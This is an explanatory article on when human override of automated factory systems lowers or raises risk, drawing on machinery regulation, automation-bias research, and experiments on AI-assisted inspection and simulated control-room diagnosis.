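# Human override of automated decisions in factories: when it lowers risk and when it raises it

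## What it means to override a machine on a production line

A person overrides an automated system when they replace, stop or block its decision or action. In a factory, the system may be a camera that sorts good parts from bad, a controller that holds a furnace at the right temperature, a switch that keeps a machine still while somebody is near it, or a program that chooses the next job. Most of these systems let people intervene, for example with a button, a key or a review before a decision becomes final.

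Engineers and lawmakers tend to count the power to override a machine as a safeguard. Automated systems fail in situations that their designers did not foresee, and a person on the spot may notice in time. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems for roughly this reason, to catch the risks that remain despite technical safeguards. But *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that oversight can also introduce errors. People overrule machines that are right, sometimes including machines that are protecting them.

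### One line, four interventions

A plant that makes steel brackets for car seats might use a press to stamp them from sheet metal. A movable guard covers the front of the press, and an interlock, a device that prevents an action while a dangerous condition holds, connects the guard to the drive. Under the European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation, the press must not start until the guard is shut, and opening the guard must trigger a stop. If an operator could reach the tool before it stops moving, a lock must also hold the guard shut until the danger has passed. A missing or broken guard component must stop the press or keep it from starting.

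Further along the line, a camera photographs every bracket, and its software drops those it classes as cracked into a reject bin. A control system tracks oil pressure, temperature and belt speed, and raises an alarm when any leaves its normal range. Scheduling software sets the order of the jobs and when the press stops for maintenance or a tool change.

People on this line can intervene in four different ways. The mildest is review, in which a person checks an automated decision before it takes effect and accepts or rejects it. An inspector takes brackets out of the reject bin, examines them under a lamp and puts some back on the belt. Each decision concerns one bracket, and nothing dangerous is moving while the inspector makes it.

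Stopping the process requires less knowledge. An operator who hears the press grinding can hit the stop button on suspicion alone, because someone can diagnose the cause afterwards.

A bypass is an override that disables a protective function, temporarily or permanently. Suppose the press jams several times an hour, and the operator tapes down the guard switch to clear the jams faster. The tape removes the protection from every later stroke of the press, whereas an inspector who misjudges a bracket affects only that bracket. The later strokes include those on the next shift, when the operator may not know about the tape.

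Finally, a person can change a plan. A supervisor might, for example, move an urgent order to the front of the queue and postpone the tool change until evening. This has no immediate effect, so if the worn tool starts to produce cracked brackets at four in the afternoon, hardly anyone will connect them with a decision made at nine that morning.

Alarms can fall into more than one of these categories. An alarm system is usually a decision aid, which gives a diagnosis or a recommendation and leaves the decision to a person. An operator who looks at an oil-temperature alarm, judges it to be false and carries on has reviewed it, while one who disconnects the sounder because it goes off all day has bypassed it.

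Gaube and colleagues use a broader notion of intervention that includes passing a case to someone more senior and retraining the system. Both belong on a well-run line. If the inspector overrules the camera about the same harmless scratch forty times a day, somebody ought to correct the camera's software. But that is a repair rather than an override, because it changes the camera's future decisions instead of dealing with one it has already made.

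### Towards the safe state, or away from it

*Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), an international standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a safe state as the state of the equipment "when safety is achieved", where safety means freedom from unacceptable risk. In practice, a machine or process in a safe state can do no harm. The press is in a safe state when it is standing still with the energy cut off and nothing left that could fall. A doubtful bracket is in a safe state when it is in the scrap bin, because it cannot give way in a crash.

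Every override on the line moves something towards a safe condition or away from it. Stopping the press, rejecting a bracket that the camera passed and shutting down the line after an alarm move towards it. Taping the guard switch, restarting after a stop and releasing a bracket that the camera rejected move away from it. The inspector's review can therefore go in either direction, depending on whether the camera passed or rejected the bracket. A supervisor's change to the maintenance plan can also go in either direction, because it may bring the work forward or put it off.

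The direction of an override matters because it largely determines the consequences of a mistake. A needless stop loses a few minutes of output and a needless rejection wastes a piece of steel, but a worker can lose a hand through a mistaken bypass. The European Union has built this asymmetry into its rules for machines. Stop controls take priority over start controls, and releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine. It may only permit a restart, which normally takes a separate, deliberate act.

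Moving away from the safe state is not always wrong. Someone has to adjust the tool, and may have to watch it move with the guard open. The regulation allows for this through a special operating mode, on four conditions that must hold together. The mode has to:

- disable every other operating mode;
- allow dangerous movements only while the operator keeps hold of a control;
- allow them only in conditions of reduced risk, with no hazard from linked sequences;
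- rule out any dangerous movement set off by acting on the machine's sensors.

If a manufacturer cannot meet all four conditions at once, other protective measures have to make the work area safe. This kind of bypass replaces the protection it removes, unlike tape on a switch.

Moving a machine towards its safe state can also cause harm. The regulation requires an emergency stop to work "without creating additional risks", and a power failure must not cause the machine to drop or throw the piece it is holding. Both rules are needed because cutting the power can itself be dangerous. For example, a magnetic gripper that loses its current drops the sheet. Stops also lead to restarts, and somebody often reaches into the machine before it restarts.

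### When there is no safe standstill

The IEC adds in a note to its definition that in some situations a safe state exists only while someone or something continuously controls the equipment. Making the resin that coats the brackets may well require such control, unlike running the press, if the resin is made in a reactor where the ingredients give off heat as they combine.

The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), which covers major chemical accidents, attributes the danger to the fact that as the temperature rises, the rate of heat production grows exponentially while the rate of heat removal grows linearly. In an invented example, the cooling water is at 50 °C and the reactor is at 60 °C, and the reaction gives off 10 units of heat a minute while the cooling removes 10. The rate of cooling is proportional to the temperature difference between the reactor and the water, and by a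 common rule of thumb, the reaction rate doubles with every 10 °C rise.

| Reactor temperature | Heat removed per minute | Heat produced per minute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 °C | 10 | 10 |
| 70 °C | 20 | 20 |
| 80 °C | 30 | 40 |
| 90 °C | 40 | 80 |

Between 60 and 70 °C, cooling removes heat slightly faster than the reaction produces it, so a small upset corrects itself. Above 70 °C, the reaction produces heat faster than cooling removes it, and each extra degree widens the gap, so the temperature rises faster and faster.

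Suppose a worried operator presses a button that cuts all power to a chemical reactor. The cooling pump and stirrer stop, but the reaction continues because the ingredients are already in the vessel. The temperature rises by an amount that depends on how much material has yet to react, and at its peak the product may begin to decompose, releasing more heat. To shut down safely, the operator must either keep the cooling and stirring running until the reaction finishes, on backup power if necessary, or stop the reaction by adding an inhibitor, quenching the mixture or dumping it. An operator who does not know this can make the reactor less safe by pressing the same button that makes the press safe.

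Heat can be a hazard even after an orderly shutdown. The HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns that a powder drier's insulation may hold heat long after it is switched off, so that leftover powder begins to decompose later, perhaps when everyone thinks the machine is out of use.

### Two ways to be wrong

Whatever the intervention, a person can err by accepting a wrong automated decision or by overturning a right one. These are the possibilities on the bracket line.

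| Intervention | Accepting a wrong decision | Overturning a right decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review | The camera passes a cracked bracket and the inspector lets it go | The inspector releases a bracket that the camera was right to reject |
| Stop | The press runs on with a failing brake | The operator stops a healthy press |
| Bypass | A faulty switch holds the press still although the guard is shut, and the crew waits | The press runs with the guard open and a hand inside |
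| Change of plan | A worn tool stays in use because the software has no record of the wear | The supervisor puts off maintenance that was due |

Wrongly stopping a machine is a much less serious mistake than wrongly letting it run. Wrongly bypassing a guard is far more serious than wrongly leaving it in place, which only loses production. "Trust your own judgement" is therefore decent advice about stopping a press but bad advice about bypassing its guard, at least where the interlock is as reliable as its designers intended. The accident at Formosa Plastics, discussed later, tests that condition.

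Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem of signal detection, the psychologists' term for picking out a signal from noise. The signal here is an error by the system. Success depends on how well the person can tell the system's errors from its correct decisions, and on how much evidence the person wants before stepping in. A manager who tells inspectors to be more critical of the camera only lowers the amount of evidence they want, so they will catch more of its errors but also overturn more of its correct decisions. To catch more errors while overturning fewer correct decisions, the inspectors need something that helps them see the difference, such as a better lamp, more time or training on real cracks. The number of mistakes of each kind they make also depends on how often the camera is wrong, which figures from a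 Siemens factory will illustrate.

### Trusting too much and trusting too little

One habit behind these mistakes is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without properly weighing other information. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes an older description from psychology, in which people take the machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

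*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines two kinds of error that result from automation bias. In a commission error, a person follows an incorrect automated recommendation. For example, the control system attributes falling oil pressure to a faulty pump, and the operator replaces the pump even though oil is visibly leaking from a hose. In an omission error, a person fails to act on a problem because the automation did not report it. For example, the operator walks past a puddle of oil under the leaking hose because no alarm has sounded.

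Complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. An inspector who rarely checks a nearly faultless camera may be using attention sensibly, so nobody can call an operator complacent without knowing how reliable the machine is. Roughly, complacency concerns how people watch a machine, and automation bias concerns how they decide once it has given an answer. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argue that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. An inspector who also has to pack boxes, for example, has less attention to give the camera.

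The opposite fault is to reject automation that should be used. The standard terms come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 called overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". They named false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and wrote that false alarms are frequent because designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose the press's gearbox fails on one day in a thousand, and its alarm never misses a failure but goes off wrongly on one day in a hundred. Over a thousand days the crew will hear about ten false alarms and one true one, so by the time the true one comes they will have learned, with good reason, to ignore the alarm.

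Not every override of a correct decision is disuse. An operator who tapes the guard switch may fully trust the interlock but defeat it because it is in the way. An inspector who relies on the camera all week can still misread a shadow and wrongly overrule it.

Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for automation that designers and managers introduce without due regard for its effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine does not do. If the bracket plant installs its camera, dismisses two of its three inspectors and gives the third only two seconds per bracket, management contributes heavily to the misuse or disuse that it may later blame on the inspector.

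### The question

When does the power to override reduce expected harm? Expected harm here means each possible harm weighted by its probability, consistent with the IEC's definition of risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm covers injury and damage to health, property or the environment. A defective product counts to the extent that it can lead to any of these, as a cracked seat bracket can.

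It is fairly common to judge oversight by its results. Gaube and colleagues assess it by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls it effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". The right comparison is between the same line with and without the power to override. It should count the brackets that the inspector wrongly releases and the strokes of the press with the guard open, as well as the defects that the inspector sometimes catches and the camera misses.

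Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions that a person must meet to reduce risk in this way. The person needs causal power, which is a real means of changing what happens. For a factory robot, this may require a stop button, but a broken button gives only the appearance of control. They also need epistemic access, which is enough knowledge to see the risk and know what would avert it. They need self-control, including the ability to keep their attention on a dull task. Finally, they need fitting intentions, which means they must want to reduce the risk. The operator with the tape has power over the press, probably understands it better than anyone else in the building, and is alert, but wants to keep it running to meet a quota. The inspector with two seconds per bracket has the right intentions and the authority to reject any part, but doesn't have time to see a crack.

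## Human review of AI inspection at a Siemens electronics factory

Mistakes in reviewing inspection decisions are easier to count than mistakes in stopping a machine or bypassing a guard, because each part is either sound or defective. Anyone who knows which parts are defective can count how often the AI was wrong, how often the inspector corrected it and how often the inspector overturned a correct decision. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) did this with experienced workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. The AI in their experiment judged 195 of 200 circuit boards correctly. On average, one group of workers finished with fewer errors than the AI, and the other finished with more than twice as many as the AI.

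### The experiment

In the summer of 2021, 48 workers each judged the same 200 photographs of printed circuit boards, in random order, on a screen much like the one they use at work. Of the boards, 172 were faultless and 28 had a defect such as a missing or wrong component. Workers clicked "approve" or "reject" for each photograph, with a picture of a faultless board alongside. The time limit of 35 minutes allowed about ten seconds a board, and workers typically took five seconds.

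An AI system gave every board a quality score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). It was trained on 200 other photographs, all of faultless boards, and scored each new board by its resemblance to them. This kind of algorithm can flag types of defect it was never trained on, but dust or a change in the light may also cause errors. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often it made them.

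Twenty-two randomly chosen workers saw only the AI's score, and the other 26 also saw a heatmap. The heatmap was a coloured layer over the photograph, bright where the board differed most from a faultless one and blue elsewhere. Both groups saw identical scores, so the heatmap did not make the AI more accurate, but it showed workers where to look.

Senoner and colleagues measured performance mainly by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faultless boards that the worker approved and the share of defective boards that the worker rejected. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because 172 of the 200 boards were faultless. A worker who approved every board would be right 86% of the time but would have a balanced accuracy of only 50%, the same as random guessing. When every score below 90 counted as a rejection, the AI alone approved 169 of the faultless boards (98.3%) and rejected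 26 of the 28 defective ones (92.9%), giving it a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

| | Balanced accuracy | Defective boards found | AI's wrong decisions corrected | AI's right decisions overturned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 95.6% | 92.9% | – | – |
| Workers with the score only | 88.6% | 82.0% | 86.4% | 6.5% |
| Workers with score and heatmap | 96.3% | 93.0% | 96.9% | 1.4% |

Workers who saw only the AI's score did worse than the AI. They would have found more defects by rejecting every board that scored below 90 without looking at the photograph. Workers with the heatmap did slightly better than the AI on average, and 19 of the 26 beat it. Workers with the heatmap were about as fast as those with only the score.

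### Errors removed and errors added

The score-only workers corrected 86.4% of the AI's mistakes. That rate alone is a poor measure of how well they reviewed, because the AI made only 5 mistakes and the workers could also wrongly overrule its 195 correct decisions.

A simple rule captures this. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the correction rate (the share of its wrong decisions that the reviewer puts right) and *w* the wrongful-override rate (the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer overturns). Out of all items, review removes errors from a share *e·c* and adds errors to a share (1 − *e*)·*w*. The error rate after review is

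*e* − *e·c* + (1 − *e*)·*w*

and review reduces errors only if

*e·c* > (1 − *e*)·*w*.

Solving for *e* gives a break-even error rate of *w* / (*c* + *w*). If the AI errs less often than that, review adds more errors than it removes.

In Zug, the AI's error rate *e* was 5 in 200, or 2.5%. An average score-only worker corrected 4.3 of the 5 mistakes but overturned 12.7 of the 195 correct decisions, ending with about 13 errors. An average heatmap worker corrected 4.8 and overturned 2.7, ending with about 3. The break-even error rate was 7.0% for the score-only group and 1.4% for the heatmap group. The AI's 2.5% lies between the two, so reviewing the same decisions increased errors in the score-only group and reduced them in the heatmap group.

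The next table shows how many errors per 200 boards would occur with better and worse AI systems if the workers' *c* and *w* stayed the same.

| AI's error rate | AI alone | After score-only review | After heatmap review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 20 | 14.4 | 3.1 |
| 5% | 10 | 13.7 | 3.0 |
| 2.5% (Zug) | 5 | 13.4 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 2 | 13.1 | 2.8 |

The AI's own errors fall tenfold from the top row to the bottom, but the number left after review hardly changes because reviewers cause most of the remaining errors. Workers who see only the AI's score reduce errors when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, but increase them more than sixfold when it is wrong 1% of the time. At the 1% rate, even workers who see heatmaps increase errors slightly.

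A better AI can therefore make useful review harmful, even though the inspectors work exactly as before. Management may not notice, because the inspectors still catch most of the AI's mistakes. The algorithm in Zug simply compared pictures using a similarity measure from 2004, so a plant that installs a current system could well be in the bottom row.

### Releasing a bad board and rejecting a good one

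So far the rule counts all errors equally, although a missed defect can do far more harm than a wasted board. Separating the errors by type gives a different result. These averages per worker are calculated from the published percentages, and their totals differ slightly from those above because of rounding.

| | Defective boards approved | Good boards rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 2 | 3 |
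| Workers with the score only | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Workers with score and heatmap | 2.0 | 0.7 |

The score-only workers approved more defective boards and scrapped more good ones than the AI did, so their review made results worse however the two errors are weighted. The heatmap workers approved as many defective boards as the AI and did better only because they scrapped about two fewer good ones. If a missed defect costs a hundred times as much as a good board, the AI's errors cost 203 units and the heatmap workers' about 197. The heatmap workers therefore reduced the cost of errors by 3%, although they reduced the number of errors by more than 40%.

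Most of the defective boards that workers approved were ones the AI had correctly flagged. The heatmap workers left only 3.1% of the AI's five mistakes uncorrected, or about 0.2 mistakes per worker. So of the two defective boards that the average heatmap worker approved, the AI had correctly flagged at least 1.8. The average score-only worker approved five defective boards, and the AI had correctly flagged at least 4.4 of them. Score-only workers approved about one in six of the defective boards that the AI had flagged.

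Workers could override the AI towards the safe state, by rejecting boards it had passed, or away from it, by releasing boards it had flagged. When the heatmap workers rejected boards, they caught nearly all of the defects the AI had missed and scrapped less than one good board each. When they released boards, they saved at most three good ones and let out about two defective ones. Releasing boards at that rate is worthwhile only if a missed defect costs less than about 1.7 times as much as scrapping a good board, which is hard to believe of any product that can hurt someone.

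This suggests letting inspectors reject any board, but requiring a second person or an electrical test before anyone releases a board that the AI has flagged. If the workers in Zug had been able to reject boards but not release flagged ones, and had otherwise behaved the same, those in the heatmap group would have each approved at most 0.2 defective boards and scrapped three or four good ones. Those in the score-only group would have each approved fewer than one defective board, compared with two for the AI, but scrapped about eleven good ones. That trade would be worthwhile if a missed defect costs more than about six times as much as a good board. Senoner and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and inspectors might judge differently if they knew they could only reject.

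In another experiment in the same publication, the reviewers leaned towards caution. The 113 American radiologists examined 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed a lung lesion. The AI assisting them found 5 of the 7 lesions (71.4%) and raised 3 false alarms. The radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions, with or without a heatmap, but each raised about 14 false alarms when they saw only the AI's score and about 10 when they also saw the heatmap.

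By the unweighted rule, this review was harmful because total errors more than doubled. But Senoner and colleagues point out that a missed lesion has more serious consequences than an unnecessary scan. The heatmap group raised about five additional false alarms for each additional lesion it found, which many patients would probably accept. Review can therefore increase total errors and still reduce expected harm, provided that reviewers err on the safe side.

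### How far the figures from Zug carry

Defects are much rarer on most lines than the 14% in the experiment. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 boards are defective and that the AI recognises defective and good boards as accurately as before. It will then flag about 93 defective boards and 173 good ones, so roughly two flags in three will be false, compared with one in ten in Zug. Inspectors who kept the heatmap group's habits would do very well here, because that group was good at accepting boards that the AI had wrongly rejected. But inspectors who find that most flags are false may start to release flagged boards while barely looking at them.

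The workers also did not know how accurate the AI was. Someone who knows it is right 39 times out of 40 may be slower to overrule it, so part of the harm in the score-only group may have come from not being told this. Afterwards the researchers asked the workers to rate how the AI had performed compared with their expectations, on a scale from 1 to 7. The heatmap workers gave it 6.1 on average and the score-only workers 5.0, although both groups had worked with the same scores.

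The sample was small because one shift could supply at most 56 people. Senoner and colleagues excluded six who ran out of time (five of them in the score-only group), one who approved every board and one whose results were far below the rest of the group's. The heatmap's effect on balanced accuracy remains statistically significant however these eight people are treated, but its effect on the share of defects found loses significance under one combination of exclusions.

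Everyone in Zug worked with the AI, so the experiment cannot show whether it helped the inspectors. An online repeat of the task with 430 laypeople included a group without AI. That group reached a balanced accuracy of 72.4%, compared with 81.4% for those given the AI's score and 87.6% for those given the score and heatmap. The AI alone reached 95.6%, so having these people review its decisions made the results worse, even though the AI helped them. Evidence that AI makes a manufacturer's inspectors more accurate therefore doesn't show that their review improves on the AI alone.

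The laypeople's break-even error rates were about 10% with the score and 6% with the heatmap, compared with 7% and 1.4% for the experienced workers. So *c* and *w* depend heavily on who reviews the parts, and also on the quality of the explanation and how the plant organises the check.

### When the highlight is in the wrong place

Heatmaps do not always help people catch an AI's mistakes. The radiologists with the heatmap corrected 50.8% of the AI's errors, compared with 57.7% for those without it. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2024) reports a study of how highlights can mislead, which used a simulated chocolate factory in a laboratory at the Technical University of Dresden.

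Thirty participants looked at pictures of a mould with 81 chocolate bars and had five seconds to decide whether any bar was faulty. Before each picture, they read an AI verdict of "faulty" or "okay". In half of the trials with AI support, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty". The researchers simulated the AI, writing the verdicts and placing the boxes themselves, so that they could control the type and frequency of its errors. In a second experiment, thirty new participants searched only for fractures, the fault people had found hardest to see.

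The table gives the share of wrong decisions without and with the boxes.

| Situation | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct "faulty" verdict, box on the fault | 19.3% → 5.0% | 32.7% → 1.9% |
| Correct "faulty" verdict, box on a sound bar | 17.2% → 27.4% | 29.3% → 54.1% |
| Wrong "okay" verdict, no box | 23.3% → 25.9% | 43.1% → 50.9% |
| Wrong "faulty" verdict, box on a sound bar | 7.9% → 8.1% | 9.5% → 6.7% |
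| All trials with AI support | 14.3% → 8.7% | 24.3% → 12.5% |

The differences in the third and fourth rows are small enough to be chance. The boxes did clear harm only in the second row, where the verdict was right but the box was in the wrong place. Many participants looked inside the box, saw a good bar and concluded that the AI was mistaken, so they released a faulty mould that it had correctly rejected. In the harder experiment, participants released the faulty mould more than half the time, about as often as when the AI had missed the fault.

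Recordings of eye movements support this account. With a misplaced box, participants in the second experiment spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They looked at the actual fault in 54% of these trials instead of 75%. (Looking is no guarantee of noticing either, as the control-room experiments in the next section show.)

This was not blind trust, because a participant who accepted every verdict would have judged all of these moulds correctly. Müller and colleagues compare the situation to an AI that labels a photograph "dog" while highlighting the grass. Nobody would conclude from the grass that the photograph shows no dog. But checking 81 bars takes more effort than spotting a dog, so participants may have checked only the evidence that the AI appeared to offer. They may also not have known that a correct verdict can come with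 a wrong explanation.

The boxes still helped overall, cutting errors by well over a third in both experiments. Based on the second experiment's figures, they would reduce errors among correctly detected faults unless more than about 55% of the boxes were in the wrong place, and in the experiment 18% were. But if a highlighting method regularly marks the wrong place for one type of fault, inspectors may release boards with that fault about half the time, even though the AI detects it. Misplaced heatmaps may also explain why workers in Zug released some flagged boards, but the published results do not show whether they did.

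The Dresden participants were not inspectors, two thirds of the moulds were faulty, and the AI was right only 70% of the time. These conditions could change how hard people search, so the mechanism probably generalizes better than the percentages. Azadi, Schobesberger and colleagues (2025), in *Do Users Exploit XAI-saliency Maps in AI-supported Decision Making?*, found something similar in a maintenance task from textile-fibre production. Users with highlights trusted the AI more and looked less at the underlying data, although their decisions came somewhat closer to an expert's. The study had only ten subjects, so it offers weak support.

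Highlights may also affect what people regard as a fault. In *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, a follow-up to the chocolate experiments, Müller and Knoll showed people bars that were all faulty to some degree and asked whether to keep or discard them. They expected heatmaps to make people discard more bars, but found no such effect overall. With a heatmap, people discarded more bars with large, inconspicuous faults and fewer with small, conspicuous ones, but only when they relied on the heatmap and did not inspect the original image. The finding matters for scratches, stains and uneven coatings, where the inspector both sets and applies the standard. Where nobody can say which decision was correct, a plant cannot calculate *c* and *w*, and a drift in its standard could go unnoticed for a long time.

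*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) showed people heatmaps, including one of a circuit board based on the Siemens case, alongside explanations written by a language model. The circuit board explanation includes advice to the worker to inspect the highlighted section closely. That advice is sensible if the highlight is in the right place, but could reinforce the Dresden error if it is not. The study measured how well people felt they understood the heatmaps and how much they trusted them, but these measures do not show whether they would catch more errors.

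### How the plant organises the check

An inspector may see a mistake and still let it pass because correcting it is a nuisance. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 online workers, though not on a factory task. The workers checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to type in the right one.

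People who had to type the correction flagged fewer figures. They let more wrong figures through but made fewer right ones wrong, so both *c* and *w* fell. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. Accuracy didn't fall even though four of the seven figures that counted towards the result were wrong, and a fall in *c* does more damage when so many figures are wrong. With an AI that is wrong one time in forty, requiring a little extra effort before each override would probably reduce total errors.

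On a line where defects can injure people, it matters whether inspectors must do extra work to reject a board or to release one. If they have to fill in a form for every board they reject, they will reject fewer boards, including fewer defective ones. Requiring the form for releasing a flagged board would instead discourage the kind of override that caused the harm in Zug.

Beck and colleagues also found that people who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it. That is a poor reason to staff an inspection station with sceptics, because anyone inclined to disagree has an advantage when more than half of the suggestions are wrong. The sceptics also overturned more correct figures, and with a very accurate AI that habit would introduce more errors than it removed.

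A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of the workers made no real difference, and neither did whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. The type of error mattered a great deal. People caught 82% of garbled numbers but just 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules. A plant that measures *c* on obvious defects will therefore overestimate it for subtle ones.

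Being watched can also change how well people use an AI's advice. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment, again outside the factory, in which workers received recommendations from an AI that was 85% accurate. When a personnel specialist could see how much they relied on it, the share of workers who matched or beat the AI fell from 24.7% to 18.5%. If a supervisor treats overrides as a sign of diligence, for example, an inspector has a reason to overrule the AI regardless of the board's condition.

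According to *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, asking people to form their own judgement before they see the AI's advice can reduce overreliance. In a factory, this would add time to the inspection of every part, and it may also make inspectors more attached to a wrong first opinion.

Many plants save time by having people check only some of the parts. *Managing human-AI collaborations within Industry 5.0 scenarios via knowledge graphs* describes an injection-moulding line on which the system may call an operator when the AI rejects a part or is unsure about it. The break-even rule supports calling an operator when the AI is unsure, because its error rate is higher on those parts. Suppose that 20 of the 200 boards in Zug had borderline scores and that these included four of the AI's five mistakes. The AI's error rate on those boards would be 20%, far above the score-only workers' break-even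 rate of 7%. If these workers reviewed only the 20 borderline boards, with the same *c* and *w*, they would leave between two and three errors across all 200, compared with 13 when they reviewed every board. Borderline boards are probably harder for people as well, so the real gain would be smaller.

Checking only the rejected parts is different because the reviewer's main role is to release parts that were wrongly rejected. A kitchen-appliance factory in Turkey largely uses this approach for final inspection. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha et al., 2026) describes a robot there that scans cooker hoods with a camera while an AI marks suspected surface defects. The AI is right about 85% of the time, and most of its errors are false alarms on white hoods, where it mistakes backlit button icons for defects. The developers considered this good enough for a pilot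 because an operator checks every region the AI marks.

That operator can correct false alarms but has little chance of finding a defect that the AI has missed. With the new system, operators looked at the product 82% fewer times, inspection time fell from 82 to 61 seconds, and the staff at the station fell from three to one. Operators also found the work less mentally demanding, which is a benefit in a tiring job. But none of the project's four targets was for the number of defective hoods that leave the line. Inspection is faster partly because operators look at the product less. Whether that is safe depends on how rarely the AI misses a defect, which can't be determined from its overall accuracy of 85%.

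Over a longer period, people who seldom inspect a part unaided may get worse at it. Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) warn in *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling* that workers may gradually lose the ability to question an AI's decisions. Their warning follows two years of workshops and interviews with manufacturers and technology suppliers, but they offer no measurements. If they are right, *c* will fall over the years, while the AI's own error rate changes with every update. A plant would then have to keep measuring both, for instance by slipping parts with known defects, and known good parts with false flags, in among those its inspectors review.

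## Wrong diagnoses in a simulated control room: the AutoCAMS experiments

Unlike an inspector, who can look at a circuit board to check a camera's result, a control-room operator who doubts a diagnosis often cannot look at the suspect valve, which may be inside a pipe on the far side of the site. The operator has to choose which readings to open on a screen and work out what they mean while keeping the process steady.

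Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied how people check automated diagnoses using a simulation called AutoCAMS, in which a decision aid diagnoses faults correctly for a while and then gets one wrong. Among participants who had never seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis before, between 20% and 74% accepted this one, depending on the experiment. Many of those who accepted it had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

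### The task

AutoCAMS simulates the life-support system of a space capsule. Five subsystems automatically control oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity until something breaks. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a version with nine possible faults in the oxygen and nitrogen supply, such as a blocked valve, a leak or a defective sensor.

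When a fault occurs, a red alarm lights up and a timer starts. The operator has to identify the cause and pick the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes a minute, during which the operator controls the affected subsystem by hand. The light then turns green if the repair was the right one. Otherwise it stays red, and the operator must keep controlling the subsystem by hand until the right repair is complete. A capsule with people in it, like a chemical reactor during a reaction, cannot simply be stopped safely, so a wrong diagnosis prolongs the danger.

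The decision aid shows a diagnosis as soon as the alarm lights up. The operator can check it against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values. Each display stays hidden until the operator clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the researchers can log what evidence each person opened before accepting the diagnosis. The simplest faults take two readings to check, and others take three or four. For the most complex faults, the readings alone fit two causes, so the operator must also intervene in the system and watch what happens.

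Operators also have two minor jobs. They log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon that appears at random about twice a minute.

### Eighteen correct diagnoses and one wrong one

In the first experiment, 56 engineering students played the operators. They spent a session of four and a half hours learning to find and manage every fault without help, and all of them passed a test on it. On the second day, the researchers divided them at random into four groups of 14. One group continued without an aid, and each of the others received a different version of it:

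- a version that only gave a diagnosis;
- a version that also listed the steps to take;
- a version that also carried out those steps once the operator had confirmed them.

The researchers told the students who had the aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

The students then worked through five blocks of 40 minutes, with six faults in each. Everyone worked unaided in the first and last blocks, and the aids were available in the middle three. The aid correctly diagnosed all 18 regular faults in those three blocks, but it misdiagnosed an extra fault at the end of the fourth block.

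Until then, students with an aid had ordered the right repair at the first attempt in nearly every case, compared with about 91% of cases for the unaided group. They had also done so faster and found the work less demanding.

| Version of the aid | Seconds to order the right repair | Seconds with oxygen out of range | Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis only | 28.3 | 142.5 | 6 of 14 (42.9%) |
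| Diagnosis and list of steps | 28.5 | 137.6 | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Diagnosis and automatic repair | 20.9 | 103.1 | 5 of 14 (35.7%) |

A single student changes the percentages in the last column by seven points, so the differences between the versions could easily be due to chance. The difference from the unaided group is much clearer, because 13 of its 14 members diagnosed the same fault correctly. The fault was not especially hard, and most of the 18 students who got it wrong with the aid would probably have got it right without it.

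Students were still better off with the aid overall. Over the 19 faults in the three middle blocks, the average aided student ordered about 0.4 wrong repairs, compared with about 1.7 for the average unaided student. Unaided students were wrong 9% of the time, while aided students were wrong 43% of the time when the aid was wrong. At those rates, the aid would have to be wrong about one time in five before students did better without it.

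The students also did better than the aid would have done alone. They corrected only 57% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with the 86% that even the score-only inspectors corrected in Zug, but they hardly ever overturned a correct one. By the break-even rule, such reviewers are worth having even when the aid is rarely wrong.

Nearly all the remaining mistakes of the students who used the aid concerned the same fault, whereas people working without an aid presumably make different mistakes at different times. If twenty plants installed the same aid, one flaw in it might mislead the operators at eight or nine of them.

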